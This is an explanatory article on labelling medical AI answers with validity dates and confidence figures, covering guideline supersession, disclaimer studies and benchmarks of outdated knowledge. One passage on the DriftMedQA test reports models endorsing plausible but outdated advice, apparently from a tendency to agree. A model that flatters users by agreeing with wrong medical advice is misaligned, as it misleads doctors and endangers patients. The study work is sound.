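# Validity Dates and Uncertainty Labels in Clinical AI Outputs

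## What the two labels are and why a medical answer needs them

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now answer medical questions from patients and clinicians. Their answers usually come as fluent prose, with no date for the information and no figure for how likely it is to be right. Two labels could supply these. A *validity label* gives the date as of which a claim held and the source behind it. A *confidence figure* is a number from 0 to 100% attached to an answer or a prediction. People who favour such labels hope that clinicians will weigh them as evidence, but clinicians may instead treat a number printed beside a diagnosis as an instruction.

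### One question, answered twice

Take an invented case. A doctor in an emergency department sees a 44-year-old woman who has been short of breath for two days and feels a sharp pain when she breathes in. She takes an oral contraceptive. Her blood pressure and oxygen level are normal. The doctor suspects a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot blocking an artery in the lungs, and asks a language model what to do next. Here is an unlabelled answer:

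> Her symptoms raise concern for pulmonary embolism, which is important not to miss. A D-dimer test is a sensible first step. If the level is raised, CT pulmonary angiography should follow promptly.

And here is the same advice with both labels:

> Estimated probability of pulmonary embolism: 12%. For probabilities below 50%, US guidance is to measure D-dimer first and scan if the level is raised. Source: AHA/ACC guideline, published 19 February 2026, with selected evidence up to April 2025. Last checked for a newer version: 1 December 2026.

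The patient, both answers and the 12% are invented for illustration and did not come from a model. D-dimer is a protein fragment that enters the blood when the body breaks down a clot, and a normal level makes an embolism unlikely. CT pulmonary angiography is the standard scan for finding an embolism.

The two answers recommend the same test, but the labelled one also gives the probability of an embolism. "Raise concern" could describe a patient with a 5% chance of an embolism or one with a 60% chance, and they need different tests. The American College of Cardiology's *First AHA/ACC acute pulmonary embolism guideline* (2026), which announced the new joint guideline with the American Heart Association, gives the rule that D-dimer testing comes first when the probability is under 50% and imaging is done straight away when it is over 50%. A doctor who sees 12% can check that the advice matches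 this rule. The figure is realistic, since about 12% of patients whom the usual clinical scores class as unlikely to have an embolism turn out to have one.

The 12% is a *patient risk*, the probability that this patient has the condition. The *answer confidence* is the probability that the model's answer is correct, for instance that it has reported the guideline accurately, and could be 95% in the same reply. A reader who confuses the two might think 12% means the model's advice is very likely wrong.

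Unlike the uncertainty label, the date shows the doctor whose advice an answer gives and what to check it against. The *Guideline for the Evaluation and Management of Acute Pulmonary Embolism* (Creager, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) draws on a literature search run between February and October 2024, plus selected studies published up to April 2025. Labelling it only "2026" would make the evidence look about a year newer than it is. In Europe the date would be 2019, the year of the latest pulmonary embolism entry in the European Society of Cardiology's *All ESC Practice Guidelines*. That list already includes several 2026 guidelines on other subjects, but neither date makes the pulmonary embolism advice wrong.

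An old source might do no harm for the D-dimer question, but it could matter if the scan finds a clot and the doctor asks whether the patient can go home. The 2026 guideline introduced five categories, A to E, for grading an embolism by symptoms and the risk of a bad outcome. Patients in A and B can often leave the emergency department safely. A model trained before February 2026 could not have learned the new guideline from its training data, but it could still answer from an older scheme in the same tone.

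### How a model comes by its answer

During training, a computer adjusts billions of numbers inside a language model so that it better predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous collection of text. To answer a question, the model uses those numbers to generate a reply one piece at a time. It doesn't consult any documents as it does this, and nothing in the process links a finished sentence to the text it came from. An abandoned recommendation and its replacement may both have influenced the same numbers.

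A model's answer also depends partly on chance, so the same prompt entered twice can give two different replies. Our doctor and a colleague at the next desk might therefore get different answers to the same question. Knebel, Priglinger and Schworm (2025) entered each test case five times for this reason in *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies*.

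The *training cutoff* is the date the developer gives as the end of the model's training data. It applies to the whole model, so it is a poor substitute for a validity label. A model with a cutoff in 2026 can still repeat advice from 2008. The usual remedy is *retrieval*, in which the system looks up documents when someone asks a question and gives them to the model with the question. A guideline retrieved this way has a title and usually a date, which the system can print.

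*Calibration* is how closely confidence figures match observed frequencies. If the figures are well calibrated, about 12 of every 100 patients given a 12% probability of embolism have one. *Discrimination* is how reliably patients with an embolism get higher figures than patients without one.

### Why a disclaimer will not do

Many chatbots already attach a caution of some kind to medical answers, but these cautions mostly don't provide the same information as the two labels. "I am an AI and cannot give medical advice" is equally true of the model's best and worst answers. A label has to vary with the answer, with a percentage that depends on the patient and a date that depends on the recommendation.

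Knebel and colleagues tested whether disclaimers give some warning of a bad answer. They wrote ten short descriptions of eye complaints in words a patient might use, put them to ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, and judged the 100 answers for potential harm. Half of ChatGPT-4o's answers were potentially harmful, as were 38% of DeepSeek R1's. For DeepSeek R1, the share of answers with a disclaimer had almost no relation to the share that were potentially harmful. Its answers on dry eye and corneal erosion (a scratch-like injury to the front of the eye) all carried disclaimers, but none of the five on dry eye was potentially harmful, while all five on corneal erosion were. Its five answers on sudden double vision were all potentially harmful, and none had a disclaimer. For ChatGPT-4o, potentially harmful answers were weakly associated with fewer disclaimers. Ten cases are very few for a correlation,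 and the researchers relied on their own judgement of harm, but the results give no hint that a reader could use disclaimers to identify harmful answers.

Disclaimers may also be getting scarcer. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, collected 500 medical questions of the kind that people type into search engines, along with 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 photographs of skin conditions. Between February and April 2025 they submitted each item three times to a range of models released from 2022 onwards. They counted a disclaimer only where the model stated outright that it was not a medical professional or not qualified to advise. For the text questions the rates by year of release were:

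| Models released in | Text answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

For images, the reported rate fell from 19.6% in the 2023 models to 1.05% in those of 2025.

The decline in disclaimers is believable, but some of the figures are less reliable than they look. The starting point of 26.3% comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The 1.05% for images seems inconsistent with the study's more detailed results. For text, the rates of the four models in the 2025 group (0, 0, 1.8 and 2.1%) do average 0.97%. For images, however, one of those models, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, still gave disclaimers on 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin photographs. Averaging the four models' image rates in the same way gives roughly 10%, which would mean that disclaimers on images fell by about half rather than nearly disappearing.

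GPT-3.5 Turbo attached a disclaimer to 80.7% of its answers on mental health but to only 0.3% of those on medication safety and drug interactions, where a wrong answer can poison someone. With images, models gave more disclaimers for high-risk findings than for low-risk ones. The presence of a disclaimer therefore gave readers a little information about the topic or the severity of the case, but that information didn't help them judge whether the answer was correct.

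*Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, 2026) seems at first to contradict this. A physician and a psychologist sorted 227 real patient queries from online consultation platforms into three levels of urgency, and Reis put the queries to four models in July 2025. Of the 908 answers, 97% advised seeing a professional, and more than 99% contained a disclaimer, a referral or both. All four models gave stronger advice as urgency rose.

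Most of the gap probably comes from differences in what the studies counted. Sharma and colleagues left out sentences such as "I suggest you consult your physician" because they are not statements about the model's limits. Reis counted them, and scored each answer by the strongest caution in it. Grok 3, one of several models tested in both studies, produced no disclaimers by Sharma's definition, but 89% of its answers contained an explicit or urgent referral by Reis's. The questions also differed, and a patient's description of an undiagnosed symptom is more likely to prompt a referral than a search query is.

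Definitions can't account for all the variation in disclaimer rates. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models in Cerebral Palsy*, a 2026 study of hip X-rays, used a definition close to the strict one and reports disclaimers in 96.9% of GPT-4o's responses. Sharma and colleagues found none when they tested the November 2024 version of that model on mammograms. On low back pain, *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* reports rates of 82.8% for text questions and 28% for questions with images, across a later set of models. The task and the wording of the prompt seem to matter a great deal, so a single rate for "AI" in general would be misleading.

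A referral that becomes more pressing with urgency is closer to a label than a stock disclaimer is, because it responds to the case. Sharma and colleagues want disclaimers to adapt similarly to the seriousness of the question and the potential for harm. But the urgency of a referral doesn't show how reliable the answer is. A correct answer about crushing chest pain should still send the patient to hospital, and a badly outdated answer about a mild rash may call for no urgency. The strength of the referral also depends on the model. For the same 227 queries, Claude Sonnet 4 gave 87 urgent referrals and GPT-4o gave 23.

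The effect of generic cautions on what people do is also unclear. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 members of the public 15 chatbot answers, which varied in accuracy and in whether they carried a disclaimer. Disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion. Participants tended to find the chatbot confident even when its wording was tentative, which is evidence against the idea that hedged prose can replace a number. And 36% agreed that an inaccurate answer about headache with disturbed vision was accurate. The survey was exploratory. The researchers did not randomise the scenarios or vary the features independently, and they asked about intentions rather than behaviour. Clinicians may also react differently from lay people.

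### Four claims

The case for labels rests on a chain of four claims, each of which could fail.

1. **A model can date its information.** In the embolism case, the label should name the February 2026 guideline because the advice on D-dimer rests on it. A plausible date that the model generated along with the rest of the prose would be worse than none, since the doctor would stop looking.
2. **A model can produce confidence figures.** In a weak sense this is trivial, because a model asked for a percentage will print one. The claim worth testing is that the figures discriminate, so that patients with an embolism tend to get higher ones.
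3. **Developers or hospitals can calibrate those figures.** A model might rank patients well and still print 12% for a group in which 30% have a clot. Someone has to measure the discrepancy and correct it, and then check that the correction holds for the patients of another hospital or another year.
4. **Clinicians will weigh the figures and not simply obey them.** This is a claim about people, and no improvement to the model settles it.

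The first claim could hold while the second and third fail, which would leave well-dated answers without usable probabilities. The fourth depends on the others, because weighing a wrong number carefully doesn't help, but it can also fail when they hold. One doctor might read a correct, well-calibrated 12% as "no embolism" and send the woman home without a blood test. Another might see a number beside a frightening diagnosis and order the scan at once. Both would be treating a probability as a directive, without asking at what level of risk each step does more good than harm. A third might learn that the patient's mother and sister both had clots, which the model was never told, raise the estimate, and then choose the test.

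## What it means for medical information to be valid on a date

A model that dates its information usually has several dates to choose from. The labelled embolism answer had three: the date the guideline was published, the date of its newest evidence and the date of the last check for a newer version. "Current as of 2026" could mean that the guideline was published in 2026 or that the last check was in 2026.

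### Six dates that "current as of" can mean

One example is the European Association of Urology (EAU) guideline on bladder cancer that has grown into the muscle or spread. Its 2024 edition is now out of date.

| Date | What happened then | For the 2024 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence search | The panel stopped looking for new studies | 1 May 2023 |
| Publication | The EAU issued the guideline | April 2024 |
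| Last review | Someone last checked whether the advice still stood | The EAU assesses new literature every year |
| Training cutoff | The developer stopped adding training data | Depends on the model |
| Retrieval | A system fetched the document to answer a question | Differs with each question |
| Supersession | The EAU replaced or withdrew the advice | 2025 edition |

The search dates reported by the EAU (2024) show that the guideline's advice was already about eleven months behind the research on the day it appeared. The edition was also a "limited update", in which the panel searched the literature for every section but revised only some of them. A recommendation in it could therefore be several years old and still have passed a recent review.

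Of the six dates, the retrieval date has the least to do with validity, although it looks the most current. A system can retrieve a guideline today that was abandoned long ago. Neither the retrieval date nor the training cutoff limits how old the information might be.

### A drug that lost its approval

One piece of advice in the 2024 edition became outdated within weeks. It concerned sacituzumab govitecan (Trodelvy), a chemotherapy drug attached to an antibody that carries it to cancer cells. On 13 April 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) granted it accelerated approval for advanced urothelial cancer, the most common kind of bladder cancer. Accelerated approval lets a company sell a drug on early evidence while it runs a larger trial to confirm the benefit. The early evidence was a trial of 112 patients with no comparison group, in which 27.7% had tumours that shrank or disappeared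 (FDA, 2021).

In April 2024, *EAU Guidelines on Muscle-invasive and Metastatic Bladder Cancer* (Witjes, van der Heijden et al., 2024) included two weak recommendations to "consider" the drug, each for a different group of patients who had already had other treatment. On 30 May the manufacturer, Gilead (2024), announced that the confirmatory trial of 711 patients had failed to show longer survival on the drug than on chemotherapy. More patients had also died of side effects on the drug than on chemotherapy. The review *Antibody-Mediated Therapies in Urothelial Carcinoma* gives the median survival as 10.3 months on the drug and 9.0 on chemotherapy, a difference that could be due to chance.

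Gilead (2024) announced on 18 October that it would give up the drug's US approval for urothelial cancer. The FDA's *Withdrawn* list dates the withdrawal to 22 November 2024. The EAU then removed its recommendations for the drug from the 2025 edition.

It is hard to say on which day the advice stopped being valid. The evidence against it became public on 30 May 2024, the drug's US approval ended on 22 November, and the EAU kept the advice in its guideline until 2025. Even the trial result is open to argument, because more patients responded to the drug than to chemotherapy (23% against 14%), and a weak recommendation to "consider" it might have been kept on that basis. The EAU's *Muscle-invasive and Metastatic Bladder Cancer* (2025) gives the lost approval as the reason for the removal and doesn't mention the trial.

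In the narrowest sense, medical advice is valid on a given date if the body that issued it has neither replaced nor withdrawn it by then. This is the easiest sense to check. By that test, a label reading "EAU guideline, April 2024; no newer edition" would have been accurate on 1 December 2024, nine days after the drug lost its approval. A label therefore has to cover not only new editions but also anything outside the guideline that the advice depends on, such as a drug's approval.

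### When a fact held and when someone recorded it

Database designers distinguish *valid time*, the period in which a fact held, from *transaction time*, when someone entered it in the database. Suppose a hospital copies the FDA's list into its prescribing system on the first of each month. The approval of sacituzumab for urothelial cancer ended on 22 November 2024, but the system would have shown the drug as approved for that use until at least 1 December. The FDA can add to the delay, because it lists a withdrawal only after it has published a formal notice or changed the drug's label.

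If the hospital stores both times, it can work out that the drug had no approval on 25 November and that its doctors could not see this in their system. Anyone reviewing a prescription from that day would need both facts. If the hospital overwrites the old entry, it loses the second fact.

Leaving old text in place causes a different problem. The FDA put a notice of the withdrawal at the top of its 2021 approval announcement but left the rest unchanged, including the sentence "This indication is approved under accelerated approval." If a retrieval system passed only the paragraph containing that sentence to a model, the model would receive a statement that stopped being true in 2024.

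Records can also be wrong about the scope of a change. The EAU panel wrote that the manufacturer had "withdrawn FDA approval for this product", but the withdrawal applied only to urothelial cancer. Gilead's October announcement listed two kinds of breast cancer for which the drug was still approved. A system that took the EAU's sentence literally could mark correct advice about breast cancer as withdrawn, so the date has to be tied to a particular use of the drug.

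### Old advice that is still right, and advice that is right in one place

*Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (Huang, Quan and colleagues, 2026) uses an older set of test questions drawn from the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of US cancer centres. The guidance behind the liver cancer questions hasn't changed since they were written, but most of the answers for the most common type of lung cancer are now out of date.

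The researchers trained a small model on current guidance and gave it both sets of questions. Its score on liver cancer rose from 63.1% to 82.1%, while its score on lung cancer fell from 32.7% to 23.2%. The lung cancer score probably fell because the model's answers were more current than the answer key, since its score rose from 44.8% to 58.4% on a separate lung cancer test with current answers. The liver and lung questions were equally old, so a publication date alone would have made them look equally reliable.

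Some medical advice is valid in one country but not in another. The EAU's 2024 edition suggested atezolizumab, an immunotherapy drug, for some patients who couldn't have the standard combination treatment and whose tumours carried a marker called PD-L1. The FDA had withdrawn its approval for much the same patients sixteen months earlier, on 2 December 2022. The EAU kept the advice, presumably because the European approval still stood, although the loss of a US approval did end another European recommendation.

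According to the EAU, US approval of immunotherapy for patients unfit for any platinum chemotherapy applied regardless of the tumour's PD-L1 status, while European approval covered only PD-L1-positive tumours. A model that gave the US answer to a doctor in Madrid could therefore be wrong even if that answer was valid in the US on the date given.

### How fast guidance ages

Several groups have used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to measure how long patients live, to measure how long guidance stays current. They follow a set of guidelines or recommendations and note when each one goes out of date.

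| What researchers followed | What counted as out of date | Share still valid |
|---|---|---|
| 17 US guidelines | New evidence called for an update | 90% at 3.6 years, 50% at 5.8 years |
| 113 recommendations from four Spanish guidelines | A new study could trigger an update | 92% at 1 year, 86% at 2, 81% at 3, 78% at 4 |
| 100 systematic reviews | New trials changed a main result, or new harms or caveats emerged | 77% at 2 years, 50% at 5.5 years |
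| 1,182 British COVID-19 recommendations | The guideline body changed or withdrew the recommendation | 50% at 2 years |

The US figures come from *Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality clinical practice guidelines* (2001). The researchers surveyed members of the original guideline panels and searched for newer evidence up to March 2000. They judged that seven of the 17 guidelines needed a major update, six needed a minor one, and three were still valid. They reached no conclusion on the last.

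The Spanish recommendations became outdated faster at first than the US guidelines, even though a whole guideline has more parts that can become outdated than a single recommendation. This is probably because the Spanish team searched more thoroughly, retrieving more than 39,000 references. The US team, according to *Current Validity of AHRQ Clinical Practice Guidelines* (2002), searched only for guidelines, editorials and reviews. It could have missed a new trial that none of these had yet discussed, unless a panel member mentioned it.

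The 19% of recommendations that were out of date after three years were not all bad advice. Of the 25 Spanish recommendations that needed updating, new evidence reversed the direction of only one, on drugs for depression. More often, the new studies changed the quality of the evidence behind the advice. "Out of date" is also a loose term, because the clinicians and methodologists who sorted the studies agreed poorly on which ones were important enough to count.

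In *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations*, McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues (2024) studied 26 guidelines that NICE, the guideline body for England, kept under continuous review from 2020 to 2022. The median recommendation lasted 739 days, or about two years, compared with about five years for whole guidelines in an earlier NICE cohort. Recommendations on drugs lasted a median of 335 days, and those on other treatments lasted 775 days.

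The overall median of 739 days probably reflects administrative changes as well as new evidence. About a quarter of the recommendations ended between day 739 and day 781, apparently because NICE closed or merged whole guidelines at once. The researchers counted each closure or merger as an end for every recommendation in the guideline.

#### From an age to a probability

A survival curve, S(t), gives the share of recommendations that are still valid t years after the starting date. Each time some recommendations go out of date, researchers divide the number lost (d) by the number they were still following just before (n). They then multiply the surviving fractions together:

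S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … for every loss up to time t

The Spanish curve measures time from the literature search, so S(3), which is 81.3%, applies to a recommendation three years after its search. If a recommendation was published three years ago and its search was done a year before that, the right figure is S(4), or 77.8%.

The choice of starting date made a larger difference in *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (2007), which covered 100 reviews that pooled the results of several trials. Of these, 23% needed updating within two years of publication, compared with 11% within two years of the end of the literature search. Seven already needed updating when they were published.

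Advice is more likely to be valid if a recent review confirmed it. Suppose someone checked a recommendation two years after publication and found it still valid. The chance that it remains valid at three years is S(3)/S(2) = 81.3/85.7, or about 95%, compared with 81.3% without the check. The date of the last review can therefore matter more than the date of publication.

All these figures are averages, and they can be badly wrong for a particular field. Reviews on cardiovascular topics went out of date at 2.7 times the rate of the others, although the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.36 to 5.34). At that ratio, when 85% of other reviews are still valid, only about 64% (0.85^2.7) of cardiovascular reviews are. Guideline bodies face the same difficulty when they set review dates. According to *Continuous surveillance of a pregnancy clinical guideline*, 14 of 35 methodological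 handbooks advise a review within two to three years. *When Should Clinical Guidelines Be Updated?* (Shekelle, Eccles and colleagues, 2001) pointed out that a scheduled review can come too early in a slow-moving field and too late in a fast-moving one.

A doctor could not have learned of the problem with sacituzumab from any of these survival curves either. When Gilead announced the trial result, the EAU's literature search was thirteen months old, and roughly nine in ten of the Spanish recommendations were still valid at that age. A survival curve can help decide how often to check a source, and it could be used in estimating confidence in an answer, but it can't replace checking the source.

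### What a complete validity label contains

A label that could handle all of these cases would need the following:

- the exact claim, including the drug or test, its use and the group of patients
- the issuing body, the title and the edition
- the country or region where the advice applies
- the date when the search for evidence closed
- the date of publication, and of any later review
- the status (current, superseded or withdrawn), with the date of any change
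- the date when the system last checked the status, and what it checked

For sacituzumab, a system that had done its checking properly on 1 December 2024 could have printed this:

> The April 2024 edition of the European Association of Urology guidelines gives a weak recommendation to consider sacituzumab govitecan for metastatic urothelial cancer after platinum chemotherapy. The recommendation applies to Europe and is based on evidence searched to 1 May 2023. A check on 1 December 2024 found no newer edition, but the FDA ended US approval for this use on 22 November 2024.

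The doctor most needs the last sentence, which comes from outside the guideline. "Last checked" should therefore always name what the system looked at, which for drug advice means the regulator's records as well as the guideline body's website. The check also needs repeating, because *EAU Guidelines on Muscle-invasive and Metastatic Bladder Cancer* (van der Heijden, Bruins and colleagues, 2026) has since replaced the edition that dropped sacituzumab.

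A busy doctor won't read seven entries beside every sentence. The source, its date and any warning about its status probably belong next to the claim, with the rest a click away. If an entry is missing, the system should print "unknown", because readers can easily mistake a missing search date for a recent one.

The training cutoff isn't on the list, but it is still worth showing when a model answers without retrieval, because the model would then have no document to supply the other entries and would have to produce them from memory, along with the advice. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested part of that ability in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* by asking models what successive editions of the same guideline had recommended.

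## Whether a language model knows how old its knowledge is

The simplest way to date a medical answer is to print the model's training cutoff beneath it, because the developer already has the date and the model needs no new ability. For GPT-5, the label would read "Based on information up to September 2024". But the label would help a doctor only if the model had learned the guidance issued before the cutoff and nothing issued after it. The doctor could then rely on the model for older guidance and look up anything newer.

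### 721 changes in guidelines

Guan and colleagues tested this in May 2026 with a question set called TempoMed-Bench. They began with 23,195 papers from PubMed Central, a free archive of medical articles, and used a language model to pick out the guidelines and link each one to earlier guidelines from the same organisation on the same topic. This gave them 3,411 chains of editions, or "trajectories". Where they had the full text of two editions, one model extracted recommendations that had changed, and a second removed pairs that didn't concern exactly the same clinical decision. Each of the 721 remaining pairs became a multiple-choice question.

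One question describes a 45-year-old Korean woman with signs of diabetes, a fatty liver, a waist of 87 cm and a body mass index (BMI) of 24.2. It asks for her diagnosis "according to the Korean Society for the Study of Obesity guideline issued in 2024". The 2022 edition set the threshold for obesity at a BMI of 25, so she would not have been diagnosed as obese. Under the 2024 edition, doctors can use waist size to confirm excess fat, and her other conditions make the diagnosis "clinical obesity". The five options are the 2024 answer, the 2022 answer, two plausible answers that are wrong under both editions, and "I do not know". A wrong answer therefore shows whether the model followed the 2022 edition or made some other mistake.

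| Model | Current advice | Outdated advice | Wrong under both | "I do not know" | Invalid reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.69% | 15.05% | 2.87% | 2.50% | 8.89% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.11% | 16.85% | 3.06% | 0.00% | 8.98% |
| GPT-4o | 44.95% | 7.59% | 1.67% | 36.67% | 9.12% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.92% | 25.29% | 14.01% | 5.59% | 0.18% |

When GPT-5 chose a wrong recommendation, it chose the outdated one 84% of the time. GPT-4o scored much lower overall, mainly because it often answered "I do not know". When it chose a recommendation, it was right slightly more often than GPT-5 (83% against 80%). The test doesn't include OpenAI's newer models, such as GPT-6 Astra, which may do better.

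Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as the year of the newer guideline became more recent, with no sharp drop at any model's cutoff. Models had missed many changes from years before their cutoff, so the first half of the premise does not hold.

The second half is harder to judge. Models correctly answered some questions about guidelines issued after their cutoff, but they may have done so without knowing the guidelines, because panels usually act on earlier trials that a model could have learned about. The options themselves may also reveal the answer, since the current recommendation is the longest option in the obesity question and in another that the researchers print in full. With 721 questions spread over almost two decades, yearly averages could hide a modest drop.

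Guan and colleagues also changed the year in each question to that of the older edition, which made the "outdated" option correct. Accuracy fell to between 25.37% and 53.89% of its level on current guidance, depending on the model. GPT-5 got 37.73% of these questions right, compared with 79.7% of the current ones. The second figure is higher than the one in the table, probably because it leaves out invalid replies and "I do not know". The year made some difference, because a model that ignored it would still have chosen the older option about 17% of the time.

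The researchers suggest that models may forget older guidance during training. Models may instead retain it but tend to give the latest advice, whatever year the question names. Either would be a problem for someone reviewing an old case, who needs to know what the guideline recommended at the time.

Search tools changed accuracy by −3.15 to +14.14 percentage points. GPT-5 gained the most, rising from 37.73% to 51.87% on the older editions. With a different search system, its accuracy on current guidance fell slightly.

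### A sharp rise for COVID-19

*Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy?* seems to show the sharp boundary that TempoMed-Bench lacks. The researchers generated 363 multiple-choice questions from recommendations that changed between the August 2021 and June 2023 versions of the Infectious Diseases Society of America's COVID-19 treatment guideline. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and LLaMA-3.3-70B, whose cutoffs fall after June 2023, each scored over 90%. GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA-2-13B, which have earlier cutoffs, did significantly worse. The researchers conclude that accuracy rises sharply once the training data cover the newer version.

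The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cutoff as well as the paper suggests. The three better models are also newer and generally more capable, and LLaMA-3.3-70B is more than five times the size of LLaMA-2-13B. A cleaner test would follow a single model across guidelines from different years, as TempoMed-Bench does. Still, the high scores show that a model can learn one guideline's changes almost completely.

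Both results can be true because a model learns about a change from what people write about it, and people write far more about some guidelines than others. COVID-19 treatment was in the news, in hospital protocols and in thousands of papers. Many of the changes had probably also appeared in versions between the two compared. A new edition of a specialist society's guideline may get only a few citations in its first year.

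A simple model shows how this produces a slope. Suppose a language model answers correctly with probability k once a change has become prominent enough in its training data, and with probability g until then. Let F(a) be the share of changes that become prominent enough within a years of publication. For guidelines published a years before the cutoff, the expected accuracy is then:

A(a) = g + (k − g) × F(a)

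For one famous guideline, F and accuracy both jump within months, with F going from 0 to 1. Across hundreds of obscure guidelines, F might rise evenly over ten years. If g is 50% and k is 90% (invented figures), accuracy would be 50% for guidelines published at the cutoff, 70% for those five years older and 90% for those ten years older. Average accuracy would therefore rise gradually with the age of the guideline, even though the model learns each change abruptly.

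There is some direct evidence that older findings are more prominent in training data. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) turned the abstracts of Cochrane reviews, which pool the trials on a medical question, into MedRevQA, a set of 16,501 questions about whether the evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. Five models' average score was lower for reviews from every year after 2016 than for those from any earlier year. They put the cutoff of all their models at 2023, so the cutoff can't explain a decline that began years before. They also found that the titles of older reviews appeared more often in the training data of OLMo 2, which is public.

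The pattern extends beyond medicine. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) reports that models do steadily worse on web text the further its date is from that of their training data. Performance drops more when the text is newer than the training data than when it is older.

### How readily models repeat old advice

A later review had changed the verdict for 512 of the Cochrane questions, which form a separate set called MedChangeQA. The eight models that Vladika and colleagues tested gave the outdated verdict on 32.0% to 40.6% of these questions. The researchers take this as a sign that all the models had memorised outdated knowledge.

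MedChangeQA shows that models answer these questions badly, but it provides little evidence about whether they prefer old verdicts to new ones. With three possible verdicts, a model that guessed at random would give the outdated one about a third of the time. GPT-4o (39.4%) and DeepSeek-V3 (40.6%) did so somewhat more often, and Llama 3.3 and OLMo 2 slightly less often. The models also scored close to chance when the researchers marked them against the latest verdicts.

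In practice, a doctor is more likely to ask about one recommendation than to choose between an old one and a new one. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*, tested this situation with a dataset called DriftMedQA. They took 195 recommendations from HIV and diabetes guidelines that were current in February 2025 and wrote a contradictory "outdated" version of each by hand. They used these to generate 4,290 patient scenarios and tested seven models on them. GPT-4o endorsed the current advice 90% of the time but rejected the altered advice only 39.5% of the time. The figures for Qwen2.5-72B were 92% and 27.8%. The much smaller Ministral-8B rejected altered advice most often, 80% of the time.

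Part of GPT-4o's high endorsement rate probably comes from a tendency to agree, since a model that agreed with everything would score 100% on current advice and 0% on altered advice. Because the researchers wrote the outdated versions, the test measures how easily a model accepts plausible but wrong advice, not how much old guidance it retains. In TempoMed-Bench, which showed the current advice beside the old, GPT-4o chose the outdated option in only 7.59% of cases. A doctor who asks "Is it right to do this?" about superseded advice may get a yes from a model that would pick the newer advice from a list.

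A model's explanation may not help a doctor recognize outdated advice. Huang and colleagues point out that the model can support such advice with evidence that was valid under the earlier guideline, which makes the error harder to notice.

### Effective cutoffs

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, introduced the term *effective cutoff* for the date up to which a model shows knowledge of a particular source, such as an online encyclopedia. They took successive versions of the same documents and measured which version a model predicted best. The usual measure is perplexity:

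perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

Here N is the number of words in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to word i, given the words before it. The version with the lowest perplexity is the one the model has learned best, and its date is the effective cutoff. Effective cutoffs were often far from the dates that developers reported. One cause is that a new copy of the web contains a lot of old text. Another is that developers' deduplication software misses many duplicates, so old versions of a document can outnumber the latest one.

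This method needs access to a model's probabilities, which many companies don't provide. Later researchers have mostly asked questions with dated answers and looked for the point where accuracy drops. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) used 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 2,226 US economic facts, such as share prices and monthly inflation. The table compares their estimates with the developer's cutoff date and the date each model gave when asked for its cutoff.

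| Model | Developer's date | Model's own date | Estimate from news | Estimate from economic facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | October 2024 | not tested | third quarter of 2024 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 | first quarter of 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February and September 2023 | second quarter of 2021 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 | not tested |
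| GPT-OSS-120B | mid-2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 | not tested |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | October 2023 | November 2024 and January 2025 | not tested |

Two dates in the news column mean that accuracy fell in two steps. On a scale from 0 to 2, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 for events before February 2023, 0.93 for those up to December 2024 and 0.05 after that. The developer's date matches only the second step. Pęzik and colleagues suspect that the steps reflect different phases of training.

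A model's effective cutoff can vary widely by subject. Llama 3.3's accuracy on economic figures fell to chance after mid-2021, yet it scored over 90% on a COVID-19 guideline from June 2023. Some of the difference comes from the kind of question, since a model needs more exposure to learn an exact share price than to learn that doctors have stopped using a drug. The estimates also depend on the threshold researchers choose. Still, a doctor who relied on the stated cutoff of December 2023 would overestimate how current the model's knowledge is by much more in some subjects than in others. None of these studies measured an effective cutoff for a medical specialty.

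Jia (2026), in *HindsightBench*, tested 15 models on economic data and found effective cutoffs up to eight months earlier than the developers' dates. The effective cutoff can also be later than the developer's date. *Re-Search* (2026) reports that DeepSeek describes some of the training data for its V4-Flash model as running to about May 2025, while Jia's audit put the effective cutoff at July. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that developers publish a cutoff to tell users when answers may become unreliable, and don't guarantee that the model has seen nothing later. Anthropic publishes both a "training data cutoff" and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", and *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of citation checkers, takes this distinction into account. The reliable knowledge cutoff is closer to what a reader needs, but it is still one date for every subject.

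Even when a model's cutoff date is accurate, the reader still has to check what has changed since then. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed intervention. The answer relied on older, less protective US limits and didn't mention that 15 had become the European Union's limit in February 2024. The model's stated cutoff is December 2023. If the answer had included that date, the reader would have known that it left out any later rules, but not that the rule on lead had changed.

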